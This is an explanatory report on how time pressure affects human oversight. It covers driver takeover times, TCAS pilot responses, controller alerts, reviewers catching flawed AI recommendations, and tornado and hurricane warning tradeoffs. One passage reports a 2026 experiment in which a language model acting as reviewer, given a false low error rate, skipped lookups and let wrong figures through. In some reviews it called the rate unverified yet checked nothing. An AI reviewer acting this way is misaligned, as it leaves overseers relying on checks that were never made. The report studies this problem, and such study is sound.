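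Drivers also responded faster in more urgent situations, so the 2.7 seconds partly reflects how little time the experimenters gave them. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people drive a simulated motorway at 70 mph and gave them requests to take over with no hazard ahead. The drivers' median time to resume control was about 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds when they were reading. Individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds, though some of the slow drivers may have been in no hurry.

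The share of drivers who need more than ten seconds to take over depends heavily on the median takeover time. Suppose takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, with a standard deviation of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale. About 1 driver in 500 takes longer than ten seconds if the median is 2.7 seconds, as when the typical driver was hurrying, compared with about 1 in 7 if the median is 6.1 seconds, as when the typical driver was reading.

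Experiments that vary the time budget (the time between the request to take over and the hazard) show that drivers perform worse when they are rushed. In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers in a simulator either five or seven seconds before they reached an obstacle. Those with five seconds acted sooner, but their takeovers were generally worse. In *Emergency, Automation Off* (2015), Mok, Johns and colleagues tested 30 distracted drivers with two, five or eight seconds. Few of those with two seconds got past the hazard safely, while most of those with five or eight did. About ten people in each group is enough to show that two seconds is too short, but not enough to estimate what percentage of drivers would fail with five.

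After taking the wheel, drivers need more time before they drive well again. In *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues switched the automation off either at regular intervals or when drivers had looked away from the road for a certain time. In both conditions, drivers took around 35 to 40 seconds to stabilise their steering. They steered more steadily when the switch was predictable.

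TinyFish, a software vendor's blog about AI agents, reports two further results. In a simulator study of 79 people, a text or a video didn't delay drivers in taking hold of the wheel, but afterwards they strayed 8 to 9 centimetres further from the centre of the lane than drivers who had kept their eyes on the road. A 2026 systematic review reportedly found that after the first response, drivers need another two to three times as long before their driving is acceptable. The article doesn't identify the review, so a designer can't check which studies the review covered or what it counted as acceptable, and shouldn't base a requirement on the ratio.

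If the ratio is roughly right, a driver who responds in 2.7 seconds needs 8 to 11 seconds in all, and one who responds in 6.1 seconds needs 18 to 24. Merat and colleagues' figure is longer still, but it measures something stricter than avoiding a crash. Regulation 157 makes some allowance for this period: it lets the car reduce its steering support gradually after the driver takes over, and requires automatic emergency braking to stay on. So ten seconds is probably enough for most drivers to respond to a clear warning, but often too short for them to recover fully, which makes the car's ability to stop by itself the more important safeguard.

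### Five seconds in the cockpit

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and estimates the time until closest approach. It first gives a traffic advisory, which prompts the crew to look for the other aircraft. If the danger continues, it gives a resolution advisory, an instruction such as "climb" or "descend". When both aircraft carry TCAS, the two units coordinate so the instructions don't conflict.

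According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), the software assumes that the pilot will begin the manoeuvre within 5 seconds of the first resolution advisory, accelerate at a quarter of *g*, and typically aim for a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute. If the system then strengthens or reverses its instruction, it assumes a response within 2.5 seconds and a stronger acceleration, because the pilot already has a hand on the controls.

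A short calculation shows what a late response costs. At 1,500 feet per minute, an aircraft moves 25 feet vertically every second. It needs about 3 seconds to reach that speed and covers 39 feet in doing so. Suppose it starts level, at exactly the same height as the other aircraft, which doesn't manoeuvre:

| Altitude | Nominal warning time | Vertical separation TCAS aims for | Achieved if the pilot takes 5 s | Achieved if the pilot takes 10 s |
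| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,350–5,000 ft | 20 s | 300 ft | 336 ft | 211 ft |
| 5,000–10,000 ft | 25 s | 350 ft | 461 ft | 336 ft |
| 10,000–20,000 ft | 30 s | 400 ft | 586 ft | 461 ft |
| 20,000–42,000 ft | 35 s | 600 ft | 711 ft | 586 ft |

Each second of delay reduces the separation between the aircraft by 25 feet. A pilot who takes 10 seconds to respond misses the target separation in three of the four bands, although the aircraft still don't collide.

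*The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports that only about 13% of pilots' responses in radar recordings from the airspace around Boston matched what TCAS assumed. In nearly two-thirds of cases, pilots manoeuvred in the right direction but more slowly or gently than assumed. In about a quarter, they manoeuvred in the opposite direction.

These percentages don't measure danger directly, because a pilot who can see the other aircraft may have good reason to think a gentle manoeuvre is enough, and many advisories occur when the aircraft would have missed each other anyway. But the pilot may be looking at the wrong aircraft, and manoeuvring against the advisory can defeat the coordination between the two aircraft's units. International procedures therefore tell pilots to follow a resolution advisory at once, even against a controller's instruction, unless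 doing so would endanger the aircraft. Airbus developed an autopilot mode that flies the advisory while the pilot monitors.

TCAS's successor, ACAS X, handles variation in pilots' responses differently. Its engineers compute a table in advance that gives the best advisory for each combination of relative position, speed and previous advice, balancing the risk of collision against unnecessary alerts. Early versions of this method assumed that the pilot always responded in the same way. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) replaced that assumption with a probability of responding at each moment, because the advice could be less safe when pilots responded differently than assumed.

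Suppose that in every second, a pilot who hasn't yet responded has a 1 in 6 chance of doing so. The average delay is 5 seconds, the same as in TCAS, but about 16% of pilots still haven't responded after 10 seconds. Software that assumes an exact 5-second delay treats those pilots as if they were already climbing. If it accounts for the whole distribution of delays instead, it can alert earlier or choose advice that still works when the pilot is slow. The same approach would suit any system that has to decide when to ask a person for an answer.

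### Conflict alerts for air traffic controllers

Controllers have their own warning, usually called the short-term conflict alert. Software projects each aircraft's track forward, typically up to about two minutes, and alerts the controller if two aircraft are about to come closer than the permitted separation.

The look-ahead has to cover everything that follows the alert. Suppose the software predicts a loss of separation in 120 seconds, then waits 10 seconds for further radar readings to confirm the conflict. Giving the instruction and hearing the pilot read it back takes 10 seconds, the pilot needs another 10 to begin the turn, and the turn needs 30 to create enough distance. The controller then has 60 seconds to decide whether the alert is real and which aircraft to move. With a look-ahead of 60 seconds, the controller would have no time to review the alert.

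A longer look-ahead gives the controller more time but makes the prediction less accurate. Suppose an aircraft flying at 450 knots turns by 30 degrees just after the software has projected it straight ahead. Ignoring the time the turn takes, the projected position is wrong by 7.2 kilometres after one minute and 14.4 kilometres after two. Radar separation in cruise is commonly 5 nautical miles, or 9.3 kilometres. The two-minute prediction can therefore raise a false alarm or miss two aircraft that will come too close.

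Engineers can remove some false alarms by giving the software the controller's instructions. If an aircraft is climbing towards another but has clearance to level off 1,000 feet below it, there is no conflict as long as the pilot levels off. But if the pilot climbs through the assigned height, a system that uses the clearance will warn later than one that doesn't. Even with a longer window, the designer has to decide whether false alarms or late warnings are worse for the controller.

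### Obeying a warning and judging one

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo aircraft collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. According to the German accident investigators, the Zurich controller handling both aircraft told the Tupolev's crew to descend about 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds later, the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system (TCAS) issued an instruction to climb, while the Boeing's issued one to descend. The Tupolev's crew briefly discussed the contradiction and followed the controller, who had repeated his instruction. Controllers in Karlsruhe had received a conflict alert about two minutes before the collision, but they couldn't reach Zurich because its telephone lines were down for maintenance.

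The Tupolev's crew had 36 seconds, which was ample time to start a climb, but they had no quick way to tell which of two sources to believe. The later emphasis on following TCAS settled that choice in advance. This works well when a warning system is right often enough and its instructions are simple, but it also takes most of the judgement out of the pilot's response. An organisation that wants a person to catch a machine's mistakes can't use the same solution, because a reviewer trained to comply within five seconds will also comply with wrong recommendations.

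Unlike an AI recommendation, a takeover request also signals that the car needs help, so a driver who believes it becomes more alert. A recommendation implies that the machine has already done the work, which encourages the reviewer to accept it. After a poor takeover, the driver gets immediate feedback from the road, but a reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation may not learn of the error until it has caused harm, if at all.

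These times can't be applied directly to the review of AI recommendations. The 2.7-second average is mostly spent noticing a signal, looking up and moving a hand or foot. A reviewer has to do at least that much before checking anything, so takeover times are a rough lower limit. The proposed five-second minimum for lethal recommendations, which draws on this research, leaves about two seconds for judgement if the reviewer was doing something else when the recommendation arrived. The controller's alert is a closer comparison because the controller must decide whether it is genuine and what to do, but the question is still narrow and the evidence is on the same screen.

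The methods used for drivers and pilots apply to AI review better than the specific response times do. Regulation 157 specifies what happens when nobody responds, and it requires the car to check that a driver is available before relying on one. The designers of ACAS X replaced a single assumed response time with a distribution. Both practices would work for an approval queue. For example, an AI system could check that a reviewer is at the desk before sending an urgent case and, if the first reviewer hasn't answered, pass it to a second early enough to give that person a full response window. Whether reviewers would spot a wrong answer is worth testing directly, because pilots in Olson and Sarter's simulator approved actions that they had the authority to stop.

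## Do reviewers catch wrong recommendations when time is short?

Reviewers miss many wrong recommendations even without a deadline, and they tend to rely on the machine more when they are in a hurry. In the clearest experiment, people rejected 59% of an AI's flawed recommendations when they worked at their own pace and 41% when a timer was running. Other results are weaker, and a few show the opposite.

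To measure how time pressure affects how often reviewers catch wrong recommendations, researchers have to vary the time allowed and make some of the recommendations wrong. If the recommendations were always right, relying on them more would look like better judgement. Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024), in *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, tested professionals who examine tissue samples. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, gave logic puzzles to people recruited online. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, had participants judge whether two photographs showed the same person.

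| Experiment | Participants and task | Time limit | Wrong advice | Correct advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rosbach and colleagues | 28 pathology professionals estimating the percentage of tumour cells | None, or 10 s | Overturned a right answer in 7% of all estimates, with or without the limit | Corrected a wrong answer in 5% of all estimates |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 316 online participants solving puzzles | None, or a suggested 60 s | Participants rejected 59% without the timer and 41% with it | Average score over all puzzles went from 0.77 to 0.74 |
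| Hua and colleagues | 129 online participants matching faces | 10, 5 or 2 s to see the faces | Cut accuracy by 31% at 10 s, 45% at 5 s and 44% at 2 s | Accuracy over all pairs rose by about 12 points at 10 s and 15 at 2 s |

The three studies count errors differently, so the percentages are comparable within a row but not between rows.

### The catch rate under a clock

In a study by Swaroop and colleagues, participants solved puzzles in which they used a list of symptoms and rules to choose a medicine for a sick alien. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a valid but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. In the timed condition, a timer turned red after 60 seconds, but participants could carry on. Those who saw the advice together with the puzzle took 76 seconds on average without the timer and 41 with it. They followed 41% of flawed recommendations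 without the timer and 59% with it (p = .008).

Their average score fell only slightly, from 0.77 to 0.74, because the advice was usually good and following it saved time. An organisation that tracked only average scores could easily overlook the fall in the catch rate. Scores for people working without any AI fell much more under the timer, from 0.66 to 0.51.

In an earlier experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched a timer on and off every five minutes. Participants followed 56% of the flawed advice with the timer on and 51% with it off, a difference that could be chance (p = .13). People who had worked with the timer kept answering quickly after it was switched off, which made the two conditions harder to compare. This also suggests that giving rushed staff more time may not slow them down straight away.

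The pathology result is harder to interpret. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images without help, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Half of the images in each round had a ten-second countdown. Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, a participant who had been right the first time followed the AI to the wrong side. Of those 38 cases, 19 occurred under the countdown.

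Reviewers must have caught fewer than 93% of the wrong recommendations, possibly far fewer, because the denominator of the resulting 7% includes every estimate made with correct advice and every estimate that the participant would have got wrong anyway. The study also had no group that repeated the task without AI, so the 7% includes some pathologists who would have crossed the 25% line the second time simply because people are inconsistent.

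Rosbach and colleagues concluded that time pressure did not make wrong advice overturn right answers more often, but did make the resulting errors larger. In these cases, the final estimate was off by 19 percentage points without the countdown and 28 with it. With only 19 cases in each group and standard deviations of 17 and 21 points, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Hua and colleagues gave participants a face recognition aid and told them, correctly, that it was right on 92.3% of pairs. Participants looked at each pair of faces, answered, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. When they had less time to look, they were less accurate on the pairs that the aid got wrong (p < .001), but this was already true before they saw its answer. Seeing the wrong answer reduced their accuracy further, but this reduction was not significantly larger when they had less time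 (p = .29). Each participant saw only two of the aid's errors at each time limit, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The published counts imply that, across all time limits, participants' final answers were right on at most about 40% of the pairs that the aid got wrong.

Reviewers can miss many wrong recommendations even without a time limit. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82% and 46%. These readers had no countdown, so doubling their time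 might have helped very little.

### Less checking

A hurried reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation may have looked at less of the evidence, or may have looked at it but given the machine's answer more weight. Better access to evidence would help in the first case but might not in the second. Most experiments record only the final answer, so they can't show which of the two happened.

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, Rieger and Manzey used mouse movements to measure how much of a simulated medical image participants inspected while searching for target letters, with or without a highly reliable aid. Participants inspected less of the image under time pressure, and less when they had the aid. This is direct evidence that people skip checks, although no patient's health was at stake in the experiment.

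The loss from a skipped check depends on how quickly errors turn up. In search theory, the usual formula for the chance of finding something within *V* seconds is

P(*V*) = 1 − exp(−*V* / κ)

where κ is the average time it takes to find it. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds on average to find the flaw in a recommendation, a full minute of checking finds 95% of flaws, 20 seconds finds 63% and 10 seconds finds 39%. Cutting the last 10 seconds from a one-minute review costs about 3 percentage points, whereas cutting 10 seconds from a 20-second review costs 24.

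There is evidence from real work at patent offices, though without AI and on a much slower timescale. US patent examiners get a fixed amount of time for each application, about 19 hours on average, and they get less when they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017), in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, followed individual examiners through a series of promotions. With less time, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them, and the extra patents were of lower quality than average. Promotion also changes other things, including pay and responsibility, but it is hard to see why more experience would lead someone to grant weaker patents.

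The rules are a plausible cause of the leniency. To refuse an application, an examiner has to find and set out grounds, usually an earlier invention. Granting it takes less work. Many approval screens for AI recommendations have the same imbalance, with one click to accept and a form to fill in to reject. Under time pressure, the form alone may lead reviewers to accept recommendations they would otherwise reject.

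### More weight on the advice

In Hua and colleagues' study, the faces left the screen before the advice appeared, so no participant could check the advice against them. Any change in their answers came from how far they trusted the aid compared with their own first impression. They changed their answer on 14.8% of pairs after a ten-second look and 17.7% after a two-second look. People who had seen the faces for only two seconds made more mistakes, so they disagreed with an accurate aid more often and had more chances to switch. The higher rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that they deferred more readily.

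*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the pathology data to measure how far pathologists moved their estimates towards the AI's. If a pathologist estimates 20% alone and 30% after seeing the AI's estimate of 40%, the score is 0.5. The average score rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = .017). In a statistical model of the final estimates, the weight on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48 with the countdown, and the weight on the pathologist's own earlier estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Both analyses use the same 28 participants, so the new one adds detail to the original finding but isn't an independent replication.

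In an experiment by Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues, people planning simulated missile strikes also used automation more when time ran short. They did not significantly change how they approached the problem, so people who use a tool more aren't always thinking less about the task.

Time pressure sometimes makes people rely less on advice. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on AI support in medical emergencies, describes an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which participants made an initial decision before seeing the AI's recommendation. They were more likely to switch to the recommended answer when they had more time. This fits Swaroop and colleagues' result if rushed people stick with whichever answer came first, whether it was the AI's or their own.

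An organisation may be able to reduce how often reviewers follow wrong recommendations under time pressure by having them answer before they see the advice. In Swaroop and colleagues' second experiment, participants working under a timer followed 44% of flawed recommendations when they answered first, compared with 59% when they saw the advice first. Answering first also took longer, 55 seconds instead of 41, so it would barely fit in a 60-second review window and wouldn't fit in a 45-second one.

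*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* tested a variant that takes less time. The person answers first and sees the AI's answer only if it differs. When the AI contradicted a correct answer, participants kept their answer 84% of the time. But they also kept 41% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, and overall performance was not significantly better than with other ways of presenting the advice. This variant suits decisions where following a bad recommendation does more harm than ignoring a good one.

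### Explanations take time

Designers often add an explanation to help the reviewer judge a recommendation. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compared AI predictions shown alone with predictions explained by a language model. The explanations changed how often people relied on the AI but didn't improve accuracy. People were best at telling correct predictions from incorrect ones without an explanation, and the most persuasive explanations also slowed them down.

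The evidence for the slowing is weak. It comes from an exploratory analysis with a p-value of .03, only the most persuasive version stood out, and response times varied widely. The participants also weren't under time pressure. But the clock started only after the last word of the explanation appeared, so the measured times leave out the seconds people spent watching the text arrive, and the delay in a real review window would be longer.

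An 80-word explanation takes 20 seconds to read at four words a second, a fairly ordinary reading speed. The duty officer in the debris-flow example would spend a third of the 60-second window reading it before checking anything.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier research in which explanations stopped people from accepting wrong advice only when the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. The explanations in the alien puzzles did this by naming a single intermediate symptom that the participant could look up in the rules. For the duty officer, "one sensor out of six, next to the quarry road" would be more useful than a paragraph on how debris flows sound.

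Reviewers who take longer to decide aren't necessarily checking the recommendation, either. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake took longer but tended to defer more to the AI when it was wrong, although this difference was a trend rather than a firm result. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), by contrast, people paid for accuracy overrode the AI's advice more often. Telling reviewers that a decision is important may therefore help less than rewarding them for accuracy, though the two studies' tasks also differed in other ways.

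### What reviewers believe about the error rate

A reviewer who thinks the machine is almost always right has less reason to check it. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) tested what happens when that belief is false. The October 2026 experiment used AI models rather than people as reviewers.

Lijo had one language model check short financial briefs drafted by another. Each brief contained nine figures from company filings, and the reviewing model could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that got through as 600 minutes. When 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure and Lijo told the model so, it made at least one lookup in every review and let no errors through. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure.

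The model corrected the wrong figure in every review where it looked up a line that exposed the error, so errors got through only when it hadn't looked. In this case, the false rate's only effect was to reduce checking. A further instruction to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model called the rate unverified and then checked nothing.

The times Lijo set largely determined this outcome. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so it was worthwhile only if more than 27 in 600 drafts (4.5%) were wrong. Skipping the check was therefore the right choice for a reviewer who believed the 3% figure. The experiment is good evidence that an automated reviewer will act logically on a false figure, which matters to anyone who uses one model to check another, but it doesn't provide an estimate of what a person would do.

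People don't apply stated accuracy rates so neatly. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study knew that the aid was right 92.3% of the time and could have matched that score by copying it, but they scored about 79%. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports an experiment in which participants sorted images of cells with a simulated AI that gave wrong advice on one type of image. People without the AI misclassified 4% of those images. With it, the error rate was 35% for people who hadn't been warned about its errors and 32% for those who had. In a second phase, the rates were 24% without the warning and 15% with it. The general warning did little in the first phase, when errors were most common. A specific one ("it confuses lorries with debris flows near the quarry") might do more because the reviewer would know where to look.

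### Why rare errors are harder to catch

Suppose that every recommendation gives the reviewer some degree of suspicion. For correct recommendations, it averages 0 on some scale, and for wrong ones it averages 2. Both vary from case to case with a standard deviation of 1, so they overlap. The reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. If *p* is the share of recommendations that are wrong, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes overall is

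1 + ½ ln((1 − *p*) / *p*)

and the catch rate follows from it:

| Share of recommendations that are wrong | Best threshold | Catch rate | Correct recommendations rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.0 | 84% | 16% |
| 5% | 2.5 | 32% | 0.7% |
| 1% | 3.3 | 10% | 0.05% |

The reviewer is equally perceptive and diligent in each row. When errors are rare, most suspicious recommendations are correct, so a reviewer who wants to be right as often as possible learns to accept them.

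The threshold should be lower when a missed error does more harm than a needless rejection. If a missed error does 20 times as much harm, the best threshold at a 5% error rate catches 85% of the errors. Out of 100 recommendations, the reviewer would stop about four of the five wrong ones and 16 of the 95 correct ones. Managers who see that about four in five of a reviewer's rejections are mistaken may press for fewer rejections, and the catch rate will fall again.

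People do behave like this when they search images. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to find tools among other objects. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did. They also gave up sooner when tools were rare, so rarity reduces checking even without a deadline. Lijo mentions this "low-prevalence effect", but the experiment with AI reviewers didn't test it.

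Reviewers may become worse at catching errors after long experience with an AI that is mostly correct. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (2025) reports that people accepted more wrong recommendations as they kept using an AI, even when they used it in brief sessions over a longer period. They could often tell good advice from bad in easy decisions but deferred much more in hard ones, where a second opinion would be useful.

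The laboratory catch rates therefore probably overstate how often reviewers would catch errors from a good AI system. Wrong or inferior advice made up 40% of recommendations in the alien puzzles and 30% in the later mammograms. If an AI errs once in a thousand cases, a reviewer who handles 60 cases a day would encounter a mistake about once every 17 working days. Such rare errors also make the catch rate slow to measure. Estimating it to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 wrong recommendations, which would require about 100,000 cases unless an auditor inserts known errors.

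### When the reviewer makes things worse

Relying on an automated aid under time pressure improves results if the aid is accurate enough. *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* describes an experiment in which people searched simulated drone footage for targets and depended more on an automated aid when they were rushed. The added reliance improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when the aid was unreliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a 2009 study by Rice and Keller in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, but under time pressure followed it and did as well or better.

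Later experiments support only part of this. Rieger and Manzey also found that a reliable aid protected people from the effects of time pressure, but people using the aid always did worse than the aid alone, however much time they had. Hua and colleagues found the same with faces. So a rushed reviewer can do better by following a good machine, but the machine alone often does better still.

Doctors who are not in a hurry can reject good advice too. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed each image before seeing the AI's answer. The two answers differed in 499 cases. Clinicians were right in 96% of the cases where they accepted the AI's answer and 32% of those where they rejected it. The rejected cases may have been harder. Still, clinicians corrected 384 errors after seeing the AI's advice and abandoned only 46 correct diagnoses.

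Whether review helps depends on the machine's accuracy, the catch rate and how often the reviewer wrongly rejects a correct recommendation. If *a* is the share of recommendations that are correct, *c* the catch rate and *f* the share of correct ones that the reviewer rejects, and if a caught error always leads to the right answer, review raises accuracy only when

(1 − *a*)·*c* > *a*·*f*

If an aid is right 92.3% of the time and a reviewer catches half of its errors, the reviewer can reject only 4% of its correct answers before review makes decisions less accurate than the aid alone. For an aid that is right 99% of the time, the limit is 0.5%. Hua and colleagues' participants rejected far more correct answers than these limits allow. If they caught 30% of the aid's errors, which fits the published counts, they must have rejected about 17% of its correct answers.

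The inequality treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but in urgent decisions they seldom are. A border officer who wrongly doubts a passport delays a traveller, while one who wrongly accepts it may let an impostor through. On the same figures, the participants' intervention would be worthwhile if a missed error was more than about seven times as harmful as a needless rejection. Many irreversible decisions would meet that condition. Closing a road for a false alarm probably wouldn't, if checking the alarm first would leave cars in the path of a debris flow while the officer decides.

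## How do hazard warnings trade lead time against accuracy of place?

Forecasters can usually warn people earlier if they accept more false alarms or a larger warning area. This tradeoff is easier to follow in weather forecasting than in most fields because weather services publish targets and results for both time and place. Most of the figures describe warnings that people issued using radar and conventional computer models. In hurricane forecasting, however, US forecasters have had to decide every few hours since 2025 how far to follow an AI model that often predicts a storm's path better than they do.

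### Tornado warnings

A US tornado warning covers an area outlined on a map and has an expiry time. A forecaster at one of the National Weather Service's 122 local offices draws the outline around the ground the storm is likely to cross. Until October 2007, the offices warned whole counties.

Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025) set out the three official measures for tornado warnings in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*. The Weather Service divides each tornado's life into one-minute segments. The probability of detection is the share of segments that fell inside a valid warning, averaged over all tornadoes. Lead time runs from when the warning is issued to when the tornado reaches each segment, and unwarned segments count as zero. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that no tornado followed.

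The goals have changed since the National Weather Service's *GPRA Performance Targets for FY 2007 President's Budget* (2006):

| Measure | Result, fiscal year 2005 | Goal for 2011, set in 2006 | Current goal | Results to fiscal year 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lead time | 13 min | 15 min | At least 13 min | Not met since 2011 |
| Probability of detection | 75% | 76% | At least 72% | Not met since 2011 |
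| False alarm ratio | 77% | 74% | At most 71% | Met in 9 of 12 years |

In 2006, planners hoped to gain two minutes of lead time. The current goals require no more lead time than forecasters gave in 2005, but fewer false alarms. The columns are only roughly comparable, because a warning for a whole county is more likely to prove correct than one for a storm-sized area, and because the Weather Service changed how it calculates lead time.

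Bewley and colleagues found that the new calculation added 0.85 minutes, or 12%, to the average since 2017, which implies an official lead time of about 8 minutes. A typical household may not get 8 minutes, because the average would be the same if half of all tornadoes came with 16 minutes' warning and half with none. In one case near Dallas in December 2022, the warning went out seven minutes after the tornado touched down, but the official lead time was still 2.65 minutes because people further along the path had some notice. For the rare tornadoes strong enough to destroy well-built houses, the Weather Service has met its lead-time goal since 2008.

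Forecasters have to decide how much evidence of rotation justifies a tornado warning. In 2005, the National Weather Service reported that better detection came with a higher false alarm ratio, and that emergency managers and journalists considered the extra false alarms tolerable if warnings came earlier. After the deadly tornadoes of spring 2011, forecasters seem to have moved the other way. Detection and lead time fell a good deal, while the false alarm ratio improved slightly. Bewley and colleagues couldn't establish the cause, but they cite Brooks and Correia's explanation in *Long-Term Performance Metrics for National Weather Service Tornado Warnings* (2018) that forecasters began to demand stronger evidence before they warned.

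Most tornado warnings are still false alarms. The agency issued 3,014 tornado warnings in 2025, according to its director, Graham (2026). At the permitted false alarm ratio of 71%, about 2,140 of them would have been false.

A longer lead time also requires a larger warning area. Suppose a storm is moving at 50 km/h and the forecaster knows its direction to within 15 degrees either side. The ground it could reach is a wedge of about 41 square kilometres in 15 minutes, 164 in 30 minutes and 650 in an hour. Doubling the lead time quadruples the area, but the tornado's path gets no wider, so most of the additional people warned will not be hit.

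New forecasting tools may ease the trade-off between lead time and accuracy of place. The Warn-on-Forecast System, from the National Severe Storms Laboratory (NSSL), predicts how storms will develop, so forecasters don't have to wait for rotation to appear on radar. NSSL's *2025 In a Flash* claims lead times of up to two hours and describes a case in Missouri in which forecasters alerted first responders more than two hours before a strong tornado. A single success chosen by the developer doesn't show the false alarm ratio. Alerting first responders was still sensible, because a fire chief can move crews on a doubtful forecast with little disruption, while a whole county can't take shelter every stormy afternoon.

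The Weather Service and its partners are also working on a recommender that would supply hazard probabilities inside the software forecasters use to draw warnings. Forecasters would then review machine recommendations directly, and each minute they spent on one would shorten the public's lead time, which averages about eight minutes.

### Do earlier warnings reduce casualties?

*Tornado Warnings, Lead Times, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2008) compared US tornadoes from 1986 to 2002. Warnings were associated with fewer injuries, with reductions of more than 40% at some lead times. Deaths fell as lead time increased to about 15 minutes. With longer lead times, tornadoes killed more people than comparable tornadoes with no warning.

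Simmons and Sutter caution against taking that last result as proof that long warnings increase deaths, because it depends on five very deadly tornadoes. The result is also probably distorted because violent tornadoes tend to come from storms that forecasters recognise early, so the longest warnings go with the most dangerous events. Adjusting statistically for tornado strength may not remove all of this distortion.

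The data are also limited. In its reply to Bewley and colleagues, the Weather Service's parent agency, NOAA, points out that fewer than 1.5% of tornadoes kill anyone. With about 1,400 tornadoes a year, only around 20 a year can be used to estimate how many lives an extra minute of lead time saves. The Weather Service also has no data on how the public responds to its warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places with a history of false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the local false alarm ratio raised expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This effect was about as large as the effect of lead time, so they concluded that the Weather Service couldn't reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to detect more tornadoes, or by detecting fewer tornadoes to reduce false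 alarms. The emergency managers who called false alarms tolerable in 2005 were speaking for people whose job is to respond to every warning.

Longer warnings can also change how people respond. *A Preliminary Look at the Social Perspective of Warn-on-Forecast* (Hoekstra et al., 2011) surveyed visitors to a weather centre in Oklahoma about how much warning of a tornado they would like. The average answer was about 34 minutes. With a full hour, respondents said they would be less likely to shelter and more likely to drive away, which could put them on a crowded road when the tornado arrived. These are stated intentions from people interested enough in weather to visit the centre, but they are a reason not to assume that the benefit keeps growing with lead time. The case for lead times up to about 15 minutes is reasonably good, but little is yet known about the effect of an hour's warning.

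### Hurricane tracks and the forecast cone

The US National Hurricane Center (NHC) predicts where a storm's centre will be at fixed times up to five days ahead. After the season, it measures the distance between each predicted position and the actual one. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, give these average errors for the Atlantic in 2025, in nautical miles (1.85 km):

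| Hours ahead | Official, all forecasts | Official, where the AI model also had a forecast | Google DeepMind's AI model | Cone radius for 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 | 20.1 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 25 |
| 24 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 39 |
| 48 | 53.4 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 62 |
| 72 | 85.2 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 95 |
| 96 | 110.5 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 134 |
| 120 | 162.0 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 200 |

The NHC narrowly missed its formal 2025 goal for the 48-hour error, which was 52 nautical miles. The 48-hour forecast matters because the NHC issues storm watches about 48 hours before it expects dangerous winds to arrive, and warnings about 36 hours before. Officials who start an evacuation at the watch stage have a forecast with an average error of about 100 km. Waiting another day would cut the error by more than a third and halve the time left to move people.

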